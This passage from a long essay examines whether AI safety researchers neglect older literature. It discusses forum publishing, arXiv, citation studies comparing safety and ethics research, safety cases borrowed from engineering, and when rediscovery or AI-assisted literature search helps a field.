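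Membership rules could also keep outside experts away. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes the experience of a doctoral student in interpretability who applied twice in 2020 and heard nothing. The student had co-written a post with a member but couldn't reply to the comments on it, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to join the forum. A moderator replied that the team had considered the student's record and decided it fell short, but admitted to a possible blind spot because the moderator hadn't looked much into the literature on interpretability.

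### Posts that search engines miss

In 2022 a forum post urged authors to put their best work on arXiv, the free preprint server where most machine-learning papers appear, so that outsiders could find and cite it. It suggested this could take less than an hour, but some commenters had more trouble. Nanda turned one of his posts into a PDF, and arXiv's moderators rejected it as a blog post. He then paid someone about $200 to typeset it properly, and the moderators rejected it again.

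Another author logged 89 hours converting a post that had taken less than 20 hours to write, not counting the research behind it. A collaborator spent perhaps another 20 to 60. The collaborator thought that the time spent on margins and scholarly style added nothing of substance, but that the extra text, figures and citations improved the work. So part of the conversion time went into scholarship that the author had been able to skip on the forum.

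Putting posts on arXiv would mainly help outsiders find forum work. Forum authors can already find older work through Google Scholar. Posting to arXiv would affect their own citations indirectly, because specialists who found the posts could point out older work they had missed.

People outside the forums may likewise miss ideas published there. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, excludes forum posts and lists this among its limitations. A scholar who relied on the review could easily reinvent an idea already published on LessWrong.

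Writing a preprint doesn't guarantee a better search for earlier work either. Manheim estimated that turning Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law into a paper took several people about a hundred hours, but the paper omitted the economics of multitask jobs. Manheim also regretted posting a different preprint, because he hadn't realised that work by Christiano and others had already superseded it.

### Krueger and the moat

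In 2023 David Krueger published a stylised account on LessWrong of his conversations with safety researchers who worked outside universities and the large AI companies. He had urged them to submit papers to machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer's summary, they answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Krueger suggested that funders might have to make grants conditional on producing work that outsiders could read and judge.

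The first of these answers bears most directly on citations, since someone who writes only for colleagues has little reason to explain how the work relates to control theory because none of them will ask. Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, argued in the comments that people can easily mistake their work for progress even when referees would quickly reject it as a duplicate. Another commenter complained of "breath-taking ignorance of existing work" and pointed to posts that applied the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models, but named no earlier work the posts had missed. That makes the charge as hard to check as Andreas's remark about probing.

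Krueger also suggested, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing protects researchers from competition. Newcomers have to approach the people already working in the area, and nobody more skilled comes along to outcompete them. Several commenters disagreed, arguing that anyone can read a forum post for free, while many journals charge for access. One thought forum authors were less protected, since academics could take their ideas without citing them. Another proposed a simpler explanation, that researchers exaggerate the burden of academic writing because they find it boring.

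Krueger answered that he was describing incentives, not accusing anybody of bad motives. Authors who post their work publicly and invite comments don't seem to be trying to build a moat, but there is some evidence that their posts have that effect. Specialists won't recognise an old theorem in a post they can't follow, and one machine-learning researcher with an academic background found forum posts harder to understand than papers. Another commenter had shown posts to people in the field who couldn't tell what the posts meant, let alone whether they were right.

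### Short timelines and dangerous findings

Many safety researchers expect very capable AI soon. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects it within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

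This is a good reason to avoid journals but a weaker reason to skip a literature search. *Alignment Gaps* asked only for a keyword search and a few sentences on the results, which would take hours rather than months.

Another proposed reason is fear that publishing a result could help somebody build a dangerous system. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure to reconcile openness with this risk and with commercial secrecy, along with a procedure for deciding disputed cases. This fear isn't among the three reasons Krueger reported. It may keep some results from being published, but it can't explain much about the forums, which anyone can read. It also doesn't explain a failure to cite a statistics paper from 1951, since the citation would reveal nothing dangerous.

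Companies have commercial reasons to hold research back. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts before release. Most of the comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. Such reviewers are unlikely to notice a missing reference to Blackwell.

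### What newcomers read and who pays them

Some people blame the advice that juniors should read less and start projects sooner. The forum's FAQ doesn't go that far, but it recommends only four introductory series, all by people within the community, and then suggests that readers write up their thoughts for LessWrong. One reader who followed the FAQ's advice in late 2021 recalled not immediately knowing of anything else important to read. Another pointed out that the list contained nothing on interpretability.

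Training and hiring also happen largely inside the community. Donors with ties to effective altruism fund many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. One such programme, MATS, pairs newcomers with mentors, and its applications have risen about twentyfold in three years. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently recruited a team, told Transformer that it is much easier to hire someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. That makes him less likely to hire someone from outside the community, such as a researcher with ten years' experience in control theory.

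I expect researchers' training to matter more than where they publish, because it determines which older results they know before they start writing.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines this system more closely. It treats AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and analyses four of its activities: online community-building through forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that the community sustains itself because its recruitment and research reinforce each other. In the paper's hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted there.

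In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed told Justin Hendrix that the group began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. Some computer science professors didn't look into the funders' ideas before accepting grants that freed them from teaching for a semester. Other people told her they didn't agree with all of the community's ideas but liked the community.

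The study helps explain how someone could become a safety researcher without encountering the older fields. By design, it largely leaves out parallel communities, so it can't show that this one is more closed than others. The study's own publication was also somewhat insular, since it appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors wanted a supportive process because earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the community or too general.

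### The case for the forums

Defenders say the forums produce better criticism than journals do. A former neuroscientist who had moved to LessWrong argued that experts discuss journal articles in private but discuss posts in public, where everyone can learn from the exchange. Researchers sometimes told another forum author, who writes about the brain, that hardly anyone but their collaborators and referees had read their peer-reviewed papers so closely. Transformer criticizes the community's insularity but also credits the forums with detailed, good-faith discussions rarely seen in traditional venues.

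Some of that criticism has been about missing citations. A commenter responded to the sparse-autoencoder post with a list of seven papers to read, and Wei Dai's comment led Carlier and Davidson to correct a claim about agency rents. Casper's criticisms and *Alignment Gaps* also appeared on the forums.

Peer review was an unreliable alternative. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and so many overworked academics have handed it to ChatGPT that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice. For years, AI safety also had few suitable referees because most academics dismissed the subject. The forums made this worse. Krueger wrote that some unsupported claims on LessWrong had convinced established researchers that its users were overconfident beginners. Those researchers had little reason to read the posts and point out what was missing.

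### Does the explanation fit the cases?

The omissions described earlier aren't concentrated in work that began on forums, as we would expect if forum publishing were the main cause.

| Work | Where it began | Treatment of older work |
|---|---|---|
| The Off-Switch Game | University research group | Named the value-of-information theorem but cited no source for it |
| Contrast-consistent search | Paper with an NLP professor among its authors | Cited no research on probing |
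| AI debate | Paper from OpenAI researchers | Omitted argumentation research and earlier debate systems |
| Variants of Goodhart's law | Forum post, later a preprint | Omitted the economics of multitask jobs |
| Carlier and Davidson on agency | Forum post | Discussed the economics in detail and consulted economists |

Critics chose most of these works because something was missing, so the table doesn't show how common such omissions are. But three of the four works with omissions didn't begin on a forum, and the forum post by Carlier and Davidson covers the older literature more thoroughly than any of them. Tai's paper on the trapezoidal rule didn't come from a forum either.

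Someone who blames the forums could reply that members keep the community's habits when they publish elsewhere. Christiano, for example, co-wrote the debate paper and was also a prominent forum author. That is plausible, but it would make the cause what people in the community learn to read, rather than the forums themselves. A better test would be to compare posts and papers by the same people on similar subjects, and check whether their reference lists improve when they write for outside referees.

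Publishing on forums probably made omissions last longer by keeping specialists from seeing them, but it doesn't explain why authors missed the older work.

### Where safety research appears now

Safety research has since become common at academic conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, NLP and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Over the whole period, 97.1% of them appeared at the machine-learning and NLP conferences, where referees are more likely to know about probes or distribution shift.

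This doesn't show that the forum authors have moved. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of the safety papers, and these subjects also attract academics with no connection to the forums. Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned). Researchers have written far more on these subjects, so much of the work presumably still appears in preprints, company reports and forum posts. For instance, Meinke's 2026 distinction between reward hacking and reward seeking appeared in a forum post.

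A new journal is meant to combine the two systems. In *An Alignment Journal*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel (2026) argue that forums and preprint servers are fast but can't certify quality, while machine-learning conferences lack suitable reviewers for some theoretical work. They plan to pay reviewers and to publish a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper's main contribution and caveats. One commenter told them that phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" made the announcement sound written for LessWrong. They replied that this was how they tended to talk, and promised to use more conventional language.

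*The Alignment Journal* (2026) announced the journal's editors, its scope and a plan to open submissions to everyone in October. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of "The Off-Switch Game", is a senior editor, and the advisers include Irving, Christiano and the game theorist Vincent Conitzer. Authors must post a preprint, which makes their work easier for outsiders to find. The journal particularly welcomes papers that connect alignment with fields such as causal inference, mechanism design and multi-agent systems. It doesn't require strict novelty and will accept work that translates or synthesises existing results, so a paper that only explained what Good's theorem implies for off switches might qualify. But for now it is unlikely to review research on human–AI interaction, the field closest to Bainbridge's work on operators.

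## What citation data show

Cases picked by critics can't show how often AI safety researchers overlook older work. Measuring that would require counting how often safety papers and comparable papers cite older fields, and repeating the counts for different years. None of the closest studies does this. Two of them compare AI safety with AI ethics, a neighbouring field rather than an older one. The larger studies of citation in AI research don't treat safety as a separate field.

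### Co-authors in safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, asked how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased decisions. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. Their main finding is a homophily (the tendency to form links within one's own group) of 83.1%. They measured this from co-authorships rather than citations, which they thought were a noisier sign of engagement.

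Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Suppose there are ten pairs of co-authors. In five pairs both people work on safety, in three both work on ethics, and two pairs are mixed. Homophily is then 8/10, or 80%. Among the pairs that include a safety researcher it is 5/7, or 71%, and among those that include an ethics researcher it is 3/5, or 60%. Both are lower than the overall figure because the two mixed pairs make up a larger share of each group's pairs than of all ten.

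Whether 80% is high depends on the groups' relative sizes. If the groups are equal and people choose co-authors at random, about half of co-author pairs will be from the same group. If 90% of the researchers work on safety, about 82% of pairs will be (0.9² + 0.1²), even if nobody prefers their own group. Roytburg and Miller's two groups are similar in size. When they shuffled the group labels among the authors, they very rarely got a figure as high as the real one.

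However, 51% of the authors in this network had papers that matched keywords from both fields, and the 83.1% doesn't seem to account for them. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, which imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each link between the fields. That means 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83%, are within a field. The three figures fit together exactly if every author is labelled either safety or ethics, so Roytburg and Miller appear to have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each to one field. Either way, the figure can't support their statement that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one subject.

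Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and checked how many pass through the best-connected authors. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the figures in their results table are for authors, not papers.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
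| Chains passing through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains passing through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The top 5% of authors have so many co-authors that they would be on most of the chains whichever field each person belonged to. The last row is better evidence of a divide, since safety and ethics researchers are harder to connect than randomly labelled ones. But people can cite someone they have never written with, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that ideas may pass between the fields without collaboration.

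### References between safety and ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, came closer to measuring citation. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to check whether each paper referred to the other field at all. They found no reference in 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers, so on this measure safety researchers were less insular.

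The model also gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how much the paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how much it combines the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 and 4 as high, so papers fall into four categories depending on whether each score is high or low.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Compartmentalized coexistence: 72 papers |
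| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Most references to the other field were superficial. Of all the safety papers, 34% mentioned ethics but still counted as disengaged.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but these scores can't show intent. A paper on protecting image classifiers from manipulated pictures has little reason to discuss AI ethics, yet it still counts as disengaged. Their results suggest that this is common, since about 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness to attacks and similar problems, compared with none of the 59 bridging papers.

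The scores are also less reliable than they first appear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not an independent check because the model's reasons had influenced the human scores.

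### How insular is the rest of AI research?

Safety researchers might cite few older works because most AI researchers do. As Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues report in *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that most works cited in NLP papers had been published within the previous five years. Also in 2023, Wahle and colleagues concluded that NLP had become more insular over time. NLP researchers were also the loudest critics of interpretability researchers.

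This habit could explain only some of the omissions in that dispute. It would be normal in NLP for a 2023 paper not to cite the first probing papers, from 2016. But control tasks date from 2019 and the removal experiments from 2021, so both were recent when Zou and colleagues left them out of the first version of their paper on representation engineering.

Most work in a growing field is recent, so a paper can cite mostly recent work without neglecting older work. If the total number of papers doubles every five years, half of all papers are less than five years old. An author who picked references at random would take about half of them from the last five years.

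*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures insularity in five subfields, using 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. It compares the number of citations within each subfield with the number expected by chance. If a subfield publishes 20% of the papers, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of all citations would be within that subfield by chance. If the actual share is 12%, the ratio is 3. The ratio was about 5.3 for computer vision, 4.6 for NLP and 4.4 for research on the web and information retrieval.

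These ratios probably exaggerate insularity in some subfields. Li and colleagues calculated the expected number from how many papers each subfield publishes, ignoring how often people cite those papers. Computer vision has the most influential conferences of the five by the study's citation measure, so it would have a high ratio even if its researchers didn't favor their own subfield.

The ratio fell from 2.0 to 0.4 for the general AI conferences but rose from 4.1 to 6.2 for computer vision. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that reliance on outside disciplines has grown, but their measure of how many disciplines papers draw on, and how evenly, barely changed. Machine learning had the most varied references, many of them to statistics.

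Safety isn't one of the five subfields, so these results can't show whether it is more or less insular than those five. But the results do show that safety researchers would not be unusual if they cited mostly their own field.

### Citing a work and using it

Counting citations gives a passing mention the same weight as a theorem the whole paper depends on. Mosbach and colleagues tried to separate the two in a study of how research on interpreting and analysing language models influences the rest of NLP. They built a network of 185,384 papers from two leading NLP conferences and the works connected to them by citation. Their database, Semantic Scholar, also estimates whether a cited work strongly influenced the paper citing it.

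They looked at the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability and analysis. These often cited interpretability work, but 28 of them were not strongly influenced by any of it. In contrast, of 456 papers strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, more than a third proposed new methods.

Research can also influence people without being cited. Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in NLP. Among those who didn't work on interpretability, 60% said it had given them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. Someone whose thinking has changed may not remember which paper to cite.

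### Safety cases

The AI safety literature on safety cases shows how researchers can cite an older field and still leave out much of its knowledge. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and industries such as car-making and healthcare later adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024.

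Suppose a developer wants to show that a language model won't lead to a catastrophe. In a safety case, the developer divides this claim into smaller ones, such as that the model won't help anyone make a chemical weapon. To support that smaller claim, the developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests and monitor its use after release. The developer has to explain why these measures are enough together, with test results as evidence, and record the risk that remains. Somebody takes responsibility for accepting that risk.

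*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews 13 works on safety cases for advanced AI, including research papers and company policies. All of them draw on safety engineering in some way, so a simple citation count would not reveal a problem. But Feakins and colleagues argue that the works leave out much of the substance of safety engineering.

Their main criticism is that most of this work is about whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas safety engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe partly because it passes tests and partly because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm.

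Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the founding papers, limit their analysis to catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This leaves it unclear whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard before it threatens harm on that scale. Another paper moves from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without the argument that should connect them.

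Clymer and colleagues gave doubtful advice because they missed the older literature. They suggested that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The *International AI Safety Report* later cited this recommendation. According to Feakins and colleagues, risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and the UK Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected them.

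Feakins and colleagues also point out that the founding papers justify safety cases on the grounds that other industries use them. Those industries use the whole method, so their experience is weak evidence for a version that leaves most of it out.

Some of the omissions were deliberate, however. Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on decisions about release and said that others could adapt their framework to decisions during training. A later paper by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues briefly discusses steps during development. Feakins and colleagues come from the older field. They describe their list of works as illustrative and didn't score it systematically. They also accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for advanced AI.

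One criticism of safety cases also has a precedent. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence about risks, because writing safety cases makes people reason worse. Safety engineers had long worried about "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what its authors already believed. Charles Haddon-Cave discussed the problem in a 2009 review of the loss of an RAF aircraft.

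### Forum posts and changing definitions

Citation databases generally leave out forum posts, as does Google Scholar. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge they may have missed influential interpretability work for this reason, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give a similar warning about their collection.

Gaps in database coverage of forum posts can make safety papers look more open to other fields than they are. Suppose a paper has 20 references: 8 forum posts, 6 recent safety papers and 6 older works from economics. Economics makes up 30% of the list, but 50% if the database leaves out the forum posts. These gaps can also hide good scholarship. Carlier and Davidson discussed the principal–agent literature in a forum post, so a study of indexed papers would miss it.

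The definition of "AI safety" can make an even larger difference. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) used a broad definition that included explainability, fairness and privacy. "Genetic algorithms" appeared as a keyword 738 times in the papers they collected. On that definition, hundreds of AI safety papers used evolutionary computation, one of the fields that AI safety researchers supposedly ignore. Juric and colleagues also wrote that publishing ideas in blogs makes "reinventing more likely", but they didn't test this.

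Widening the definition of a safety paper over time can create a trend by itself. Suppose 10% of the references in forum authors' papers are to older fields, and 30% in other academics' papers. If forum authors write 80% of safety papers one year and 20% a few years later, the average rises from 14% to 26%, although neither group has changed its citation habits.

### A study that would answer the question

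Navaie's planned study has several of the right features, though it doesn't look at whether papers cite older fields. He registered his plan in advance so that he can't adjust the method to suit the results. He will take a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four areas, and two people will code each one. None of the ten papers in his pilot cited an independent check of its central claim, but because the sample was so small, the true share of papers that do could be as high as 28%.

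A study of missing citations would start with a list of older works for each topic. Specialists in the older field should write it before they see the safety papers, because otherwise they might list whatever those papers left out. For the off-switch problem, the list might include Good's note on the value of information and Bainbridge's paper on operators. A textbook or survey that covers the same result should count too. The researchers would also have to check that an author could have found each work with an ordinary search.

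They would then draw safety papers and forum posts at random, using both a narrow and a broad definition of safety, and report the results for each definition separately. They would match each paper or post with a control paper from outside the community on the same topic, from the same year and with a similar number of references. For contrast-consistent search, the control could be another 2022 paper on reading information from a language model's activations. Few people outside the community have written about off switches, so the control for a paper on that topic might have to be a machine-learning paper that applies decision theory to a different problem.

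The researchers should use the first public version of each paper and record later corrections separately. Elhage and colleagues, for instance, revised their paper to add the most important reference on superposition that they had left out.

Two coders would then judge what each paper does with the older work, ideally without seeing the authors' names or where the paper appeared.

| Level | What the paper does | Example |
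|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't mention the older work | No reference to research on human operators |
| 1 | Mentions it in passing | Lists Bainbridge among papers on automation |
| 2 | Discusses a specific finding | Explains that operators lose skills they don't use |
| 3 | Relies on it | Lets the human's error rate rise as she gets out of practice |

A useful test for level 1 is whether you could delete the citation without changing anything else in the paper. A language model could do a first round of coding, but the low initial agreement in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study suggests that people would need to check the results carefully.

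The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose 60% of the control papers and 45% of the safety papers reach level 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 175 papers in each group. With 30 in each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 25 percentage points, so they could easily miss it.

Testing whether safety researchers have become better at citing older work would require safety papers and controls from several periods. If the share of safety papers at level 2 or above rose from 30% to 50% while the share of controls rose from 45% to 60%, three-quarters of the safety papers' improvement would match the change in the wider field.

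## General defences of working without the older literature

Even if such a study found that safety researchers cite older work less than comparable authors do, some of these researchers would answer that this does little harm. They could offer several reasons, which apply to any field. A reason may show that a researcher acted sensibly, or that her field is better off, without showing both.

### How far a paper has to look

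One reader compared parts of *Alignment Gaps* to asking why a paper on human psychology ignored mice. The reader thought psychologists who study people should know that research on mice exists, and perhaps some of its highlights, but needn't discuss it in every paper. Similarly, a paper on interpreting deep neural networks can leave out decision trees. But the reader expected anyone who starts translating parts of a network into a formal language to cite the older field, because that is what the older field does.

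The post's author replied that researchers don't have to cite everything generally relevant. They only have to search for closely related work, then mention it, use it or rule it out. The author approved of a leading interpretability paper that explained why an older family of methods was unsuitable. The aim is to let readers connect the two bodies of work, which often takes only one sentence.

The reply is harder to apply when many fields are fairly close. *Alignment Gaps* says it will explain only why the older research is relevant, not how it would solve safety problems. Without that second explanation, an author can't easily tell a close precedent from a distant one, and adding a sentence on every neighbouring field would soon fill a page that helps nobody. So this defence excuses leaving out distant work, but it doesn't cover the debate paper, which designs a game of argument without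 mentioning earlier ones.

The duty also depends on who is writing. One answer to the forum question *What are some ideas that LessWrong has reinvented?* was that reinvention usually matters little and only people doing active research or outreach should worry about it. A student who thinks superposition is a LessWrong idea does no material harm.

### Whether reinvention produces insight

One reader strongly downvoted Casper's post on reinvented interpretability work because they considered reinventing and reframing valuable. Casper answered that he knew of no good case for isolation, renaming or reinvention, and asked for one. The reader linked to the essay *Nothing New: Productive Reframing*, which argues that people don't see all the consequences of what they know, so a new formulation of an old theory can lead them to ones they had missed.

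The essay's main example is classical mechanics. Suppose a particle of mass 1, with no force acting on it, starts at position 0 and reaches position 2 two seconds later. By Newton's laws its speed is constant, so after one second it is at position 1. A later formulation gives every possible path a number called its action, and the particle follows a path for which small changes make almost no difference to the action. With no forces, the action is the kinetic energy added up over time. If the particle is at *x* after one second and moves steadily before and after, the action is

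½*x*² + ½(2 − *x*)²,

which is smallest at *x* = 1. The answer is the same, but the second method also assigns a number to paths the particle doesn't take. The physicist Richard Feynman later used those numbers in a version of quantum mechanics in which every path contributes.

In his 1965 Nobel lecture, Feynman made the best general case for reframing. He said that two theories with identical predictions are scientifically indistinguishable but "not psychologically identical", because they suggest different changes to someone trying to go beyond what is known. He wanted students, as a group, to learn a variety of viewpoints, in case the truth lay in an unfashionable direction. He also warned that a person who develops an unusual viewpoint will most likely get nothing from it.

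*In defence of ignorant thinking* similarly advises newcomers to think about a subject before reading much, because it is hard to see a problem afresh after learning somebody else's way of describing it. Most of their attempts will fail, so the field may gain from this habit while the individual loses time. Some alignment researchers already work this way. *Under what circumstances is "don't look at existing research" good advice?* quotes one who begins by ignoring earlier thinking, which he expects to be "confused and unhelpful". Another researcher replied that working from first principles gives a deeper understanding, including of why some approaches fail, but takes so long that it is almost never worthwhile.

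None of this justifies publishing before reading. Feynman checked his new rules against every problem that physicists had already solved in electrodynamics until he was sure they agreed. He had also learned by reinventing. In recollections published by Caltech, he said that at about 14 he had reached the mathematics of 1739, and that he later reached a method from the 1890s. He realised that he had reached problems that were still unsolved only when he read a book by Paul Dirac, who wrote at the end that the subject needed new ideas.

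Casper accepted that some reframings are productive, but said the essay didn't make him glad that two groups were doing redundant work on superposition. Another commenter thought it was up to Casper to show the harm. There is a specific case for the newer framing. Research on disentanglement mostly assumed fewer factors than dimensions, while Elhage and colleagues assumed more, which led safety researchers to look for very large dictionaries of features. This is the kind of different next step Feynman had in mind. But the benefit came from the new assumption, and citing Arora and colleagues from the start would not have reduced it.

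Readers of the essay also made suggestions about manners. One pointed out that if authors don't say how an idea relates to earlier work, people who know that work can't tell whether the post is worth reading. Another passed on a story about a yeshiva, a school for studying Jewish religious texts, where everybody celebrated when a student rediscovered an earlier writer's argument, and the older the writer, the better.

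### What a search costs

Searching takes time, and a researcher may not know what words an older field used. Let *p* be the chance that somebody has published a result that would replace her planned work, *q* the chance that she finds it if it exists, *D* the hours her own work would take and *r* the hours needed to understand and adapt the older result. On average, a search saves her

*p* × *q* × (*D* − *r*) hours.

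The numbers below are invented. They assume a 300-hour project, a 20% chance that a usable result exists and 50 hours to adapt it.

| Kind of search | Hours spent | Chance of finding the result | Expected hours saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, familiar terms | 20 | 80% | 40 | +20 |
| By hand, unfamiliar terms | 20 | 20% | 10 | −10 |
| With AI, unfamiliar terms | 4 | 50% | 25 | +21 |

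In the middle row, the researcher saves time by skipping the search, but that calculation counts only her own hours. Suppose two later groups build on her paper, and each wastes 150 hours that the older result would have saved. Her search would then save another 0.2 × 0.2 × 300 = 12 hours on average. That brings the total saving to 22 hours for a search that takes 20, so skipping it is slightly worse for the field even though it makes sense for her.

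AI has made this defence much weaker, because it helps most where the vocabulary differs. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. One problem was about integrals of |*f*|^(−λ) along a path. The answer was in a 1984 paper about integrals of e^(−*F*) that doesn't mention Erdős or his question. Setting *F* = λ log|*f*| turns one expression into the other, but no obvious keyword connects them. A mathematician can now paste in the problem statement instead of guessing the search phrase.

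Developers have since built tools for this purpose. *pAI/MSc* (2026) describes a research system whose literature agent must assume a claim is already known and look for proof. *ScholarStack* (2026) describes one that splits a proposed contribution into its problem, mechanism and setting, and matches different names for the same thing.

These searches still miss many relevant papers. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven research agents could find the papers that experts had cited in 72 surveys about language models. The best agent found 20.92% of them, and a retest with three current agents reached at most 25.14%. Most authors face an easier task, since each survey cites about 53 of these papers and someone checking a single result may need to find only one. But a search that finds nothing is still weak evidence that a result is new. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*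 (2026) explains that calling a result new means only that it wasn't found in the accessible literature.

Checking can also remain slow. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 of the Erdős problems. Their longest and hardest step was checking whether the solutions were already in print and whether they answered the intended questions. This check reduced the number of new solutions from nine to five.

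AI can cause rediscoveries as well as prevent them, because a model may reproduce something from its training data without naming the source. In an account included by Bubeck and colleagues, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 about a question in coding theory that had interested them for years. It gave them a proof of half the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier, using the same proof that GPT-5 gave them. GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper when given a description of the question in a new query. Guruswami and Gopalan had lost little and had enjoyed solving the problem, but they still owed Alon the credit and gave it to him.

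Most of the omissions described earlier date from before these tools, so it would be unfair to judge them by how easy searching is now. But some of them didn't involve unfamiliar terms. Burns and colleagues called their classifier a probe, and searching for that word would have been enough to find the older work.

### When agreement is evidence

If two groups reach the same conclusion separately, that is some evidence that it is right. Feynman described a physics meeting where a colleague named Slotnick presented a calculation that had taken him six months. Feynman wasn't yet sure of his own new methods, so he spent an evening using them on a more general version of the problem. When he set one variable to zero, he got Slotnick's answers, which convinced him that the methods worked.

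Agreement between groups is weaker evidence if they could have made the same mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and that a group accepts 80% of right ideas and 20% of wrong ones. If one group accepts the idea, the chance rises to 80%. If a second group accepts it independently, the chance rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. But if both groups rely on the same assumption, so that they always judge correctly or incorrectly together, the chance stays at 80%.

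The Erdős problems illustrate both a shared source and a shared error. The DeepMind system found a counterexample to one conjecture, and a combination of two other AI systems separately found the same one. People later noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese mathematics competition, so the systems may have learned from the same source. Anyone can check that the counterexample is correct, but the agreement adds little evidence. Of the DeepMind system's 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended. In another case, the mistake was in Erdős's own paper, so careful people working from it could all have agreed on an answer to the wrong question.

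Agreement between older and newer work is more informative about specification gaming than about off switches. Researchers saw specification gaming in evolved creatures and circuits, and again in reinforcement learning, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one kind of learning system. Good's theorem and the Off-Switch Game both assume that information is free, so their agreement is no evidence that it would be free for a real machine consulting people.

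Rediscovery therefore benefits the field only under some conditions, including that somebody notices that the new result matches the older one. Until then, each community has only its own evidence. This benefit is also a poor excuse for a researcher who repeats older work, unless she set out to test it, as Feynman did with Slotnick's result.

### Old ideas that nobody had applied to advanced AI

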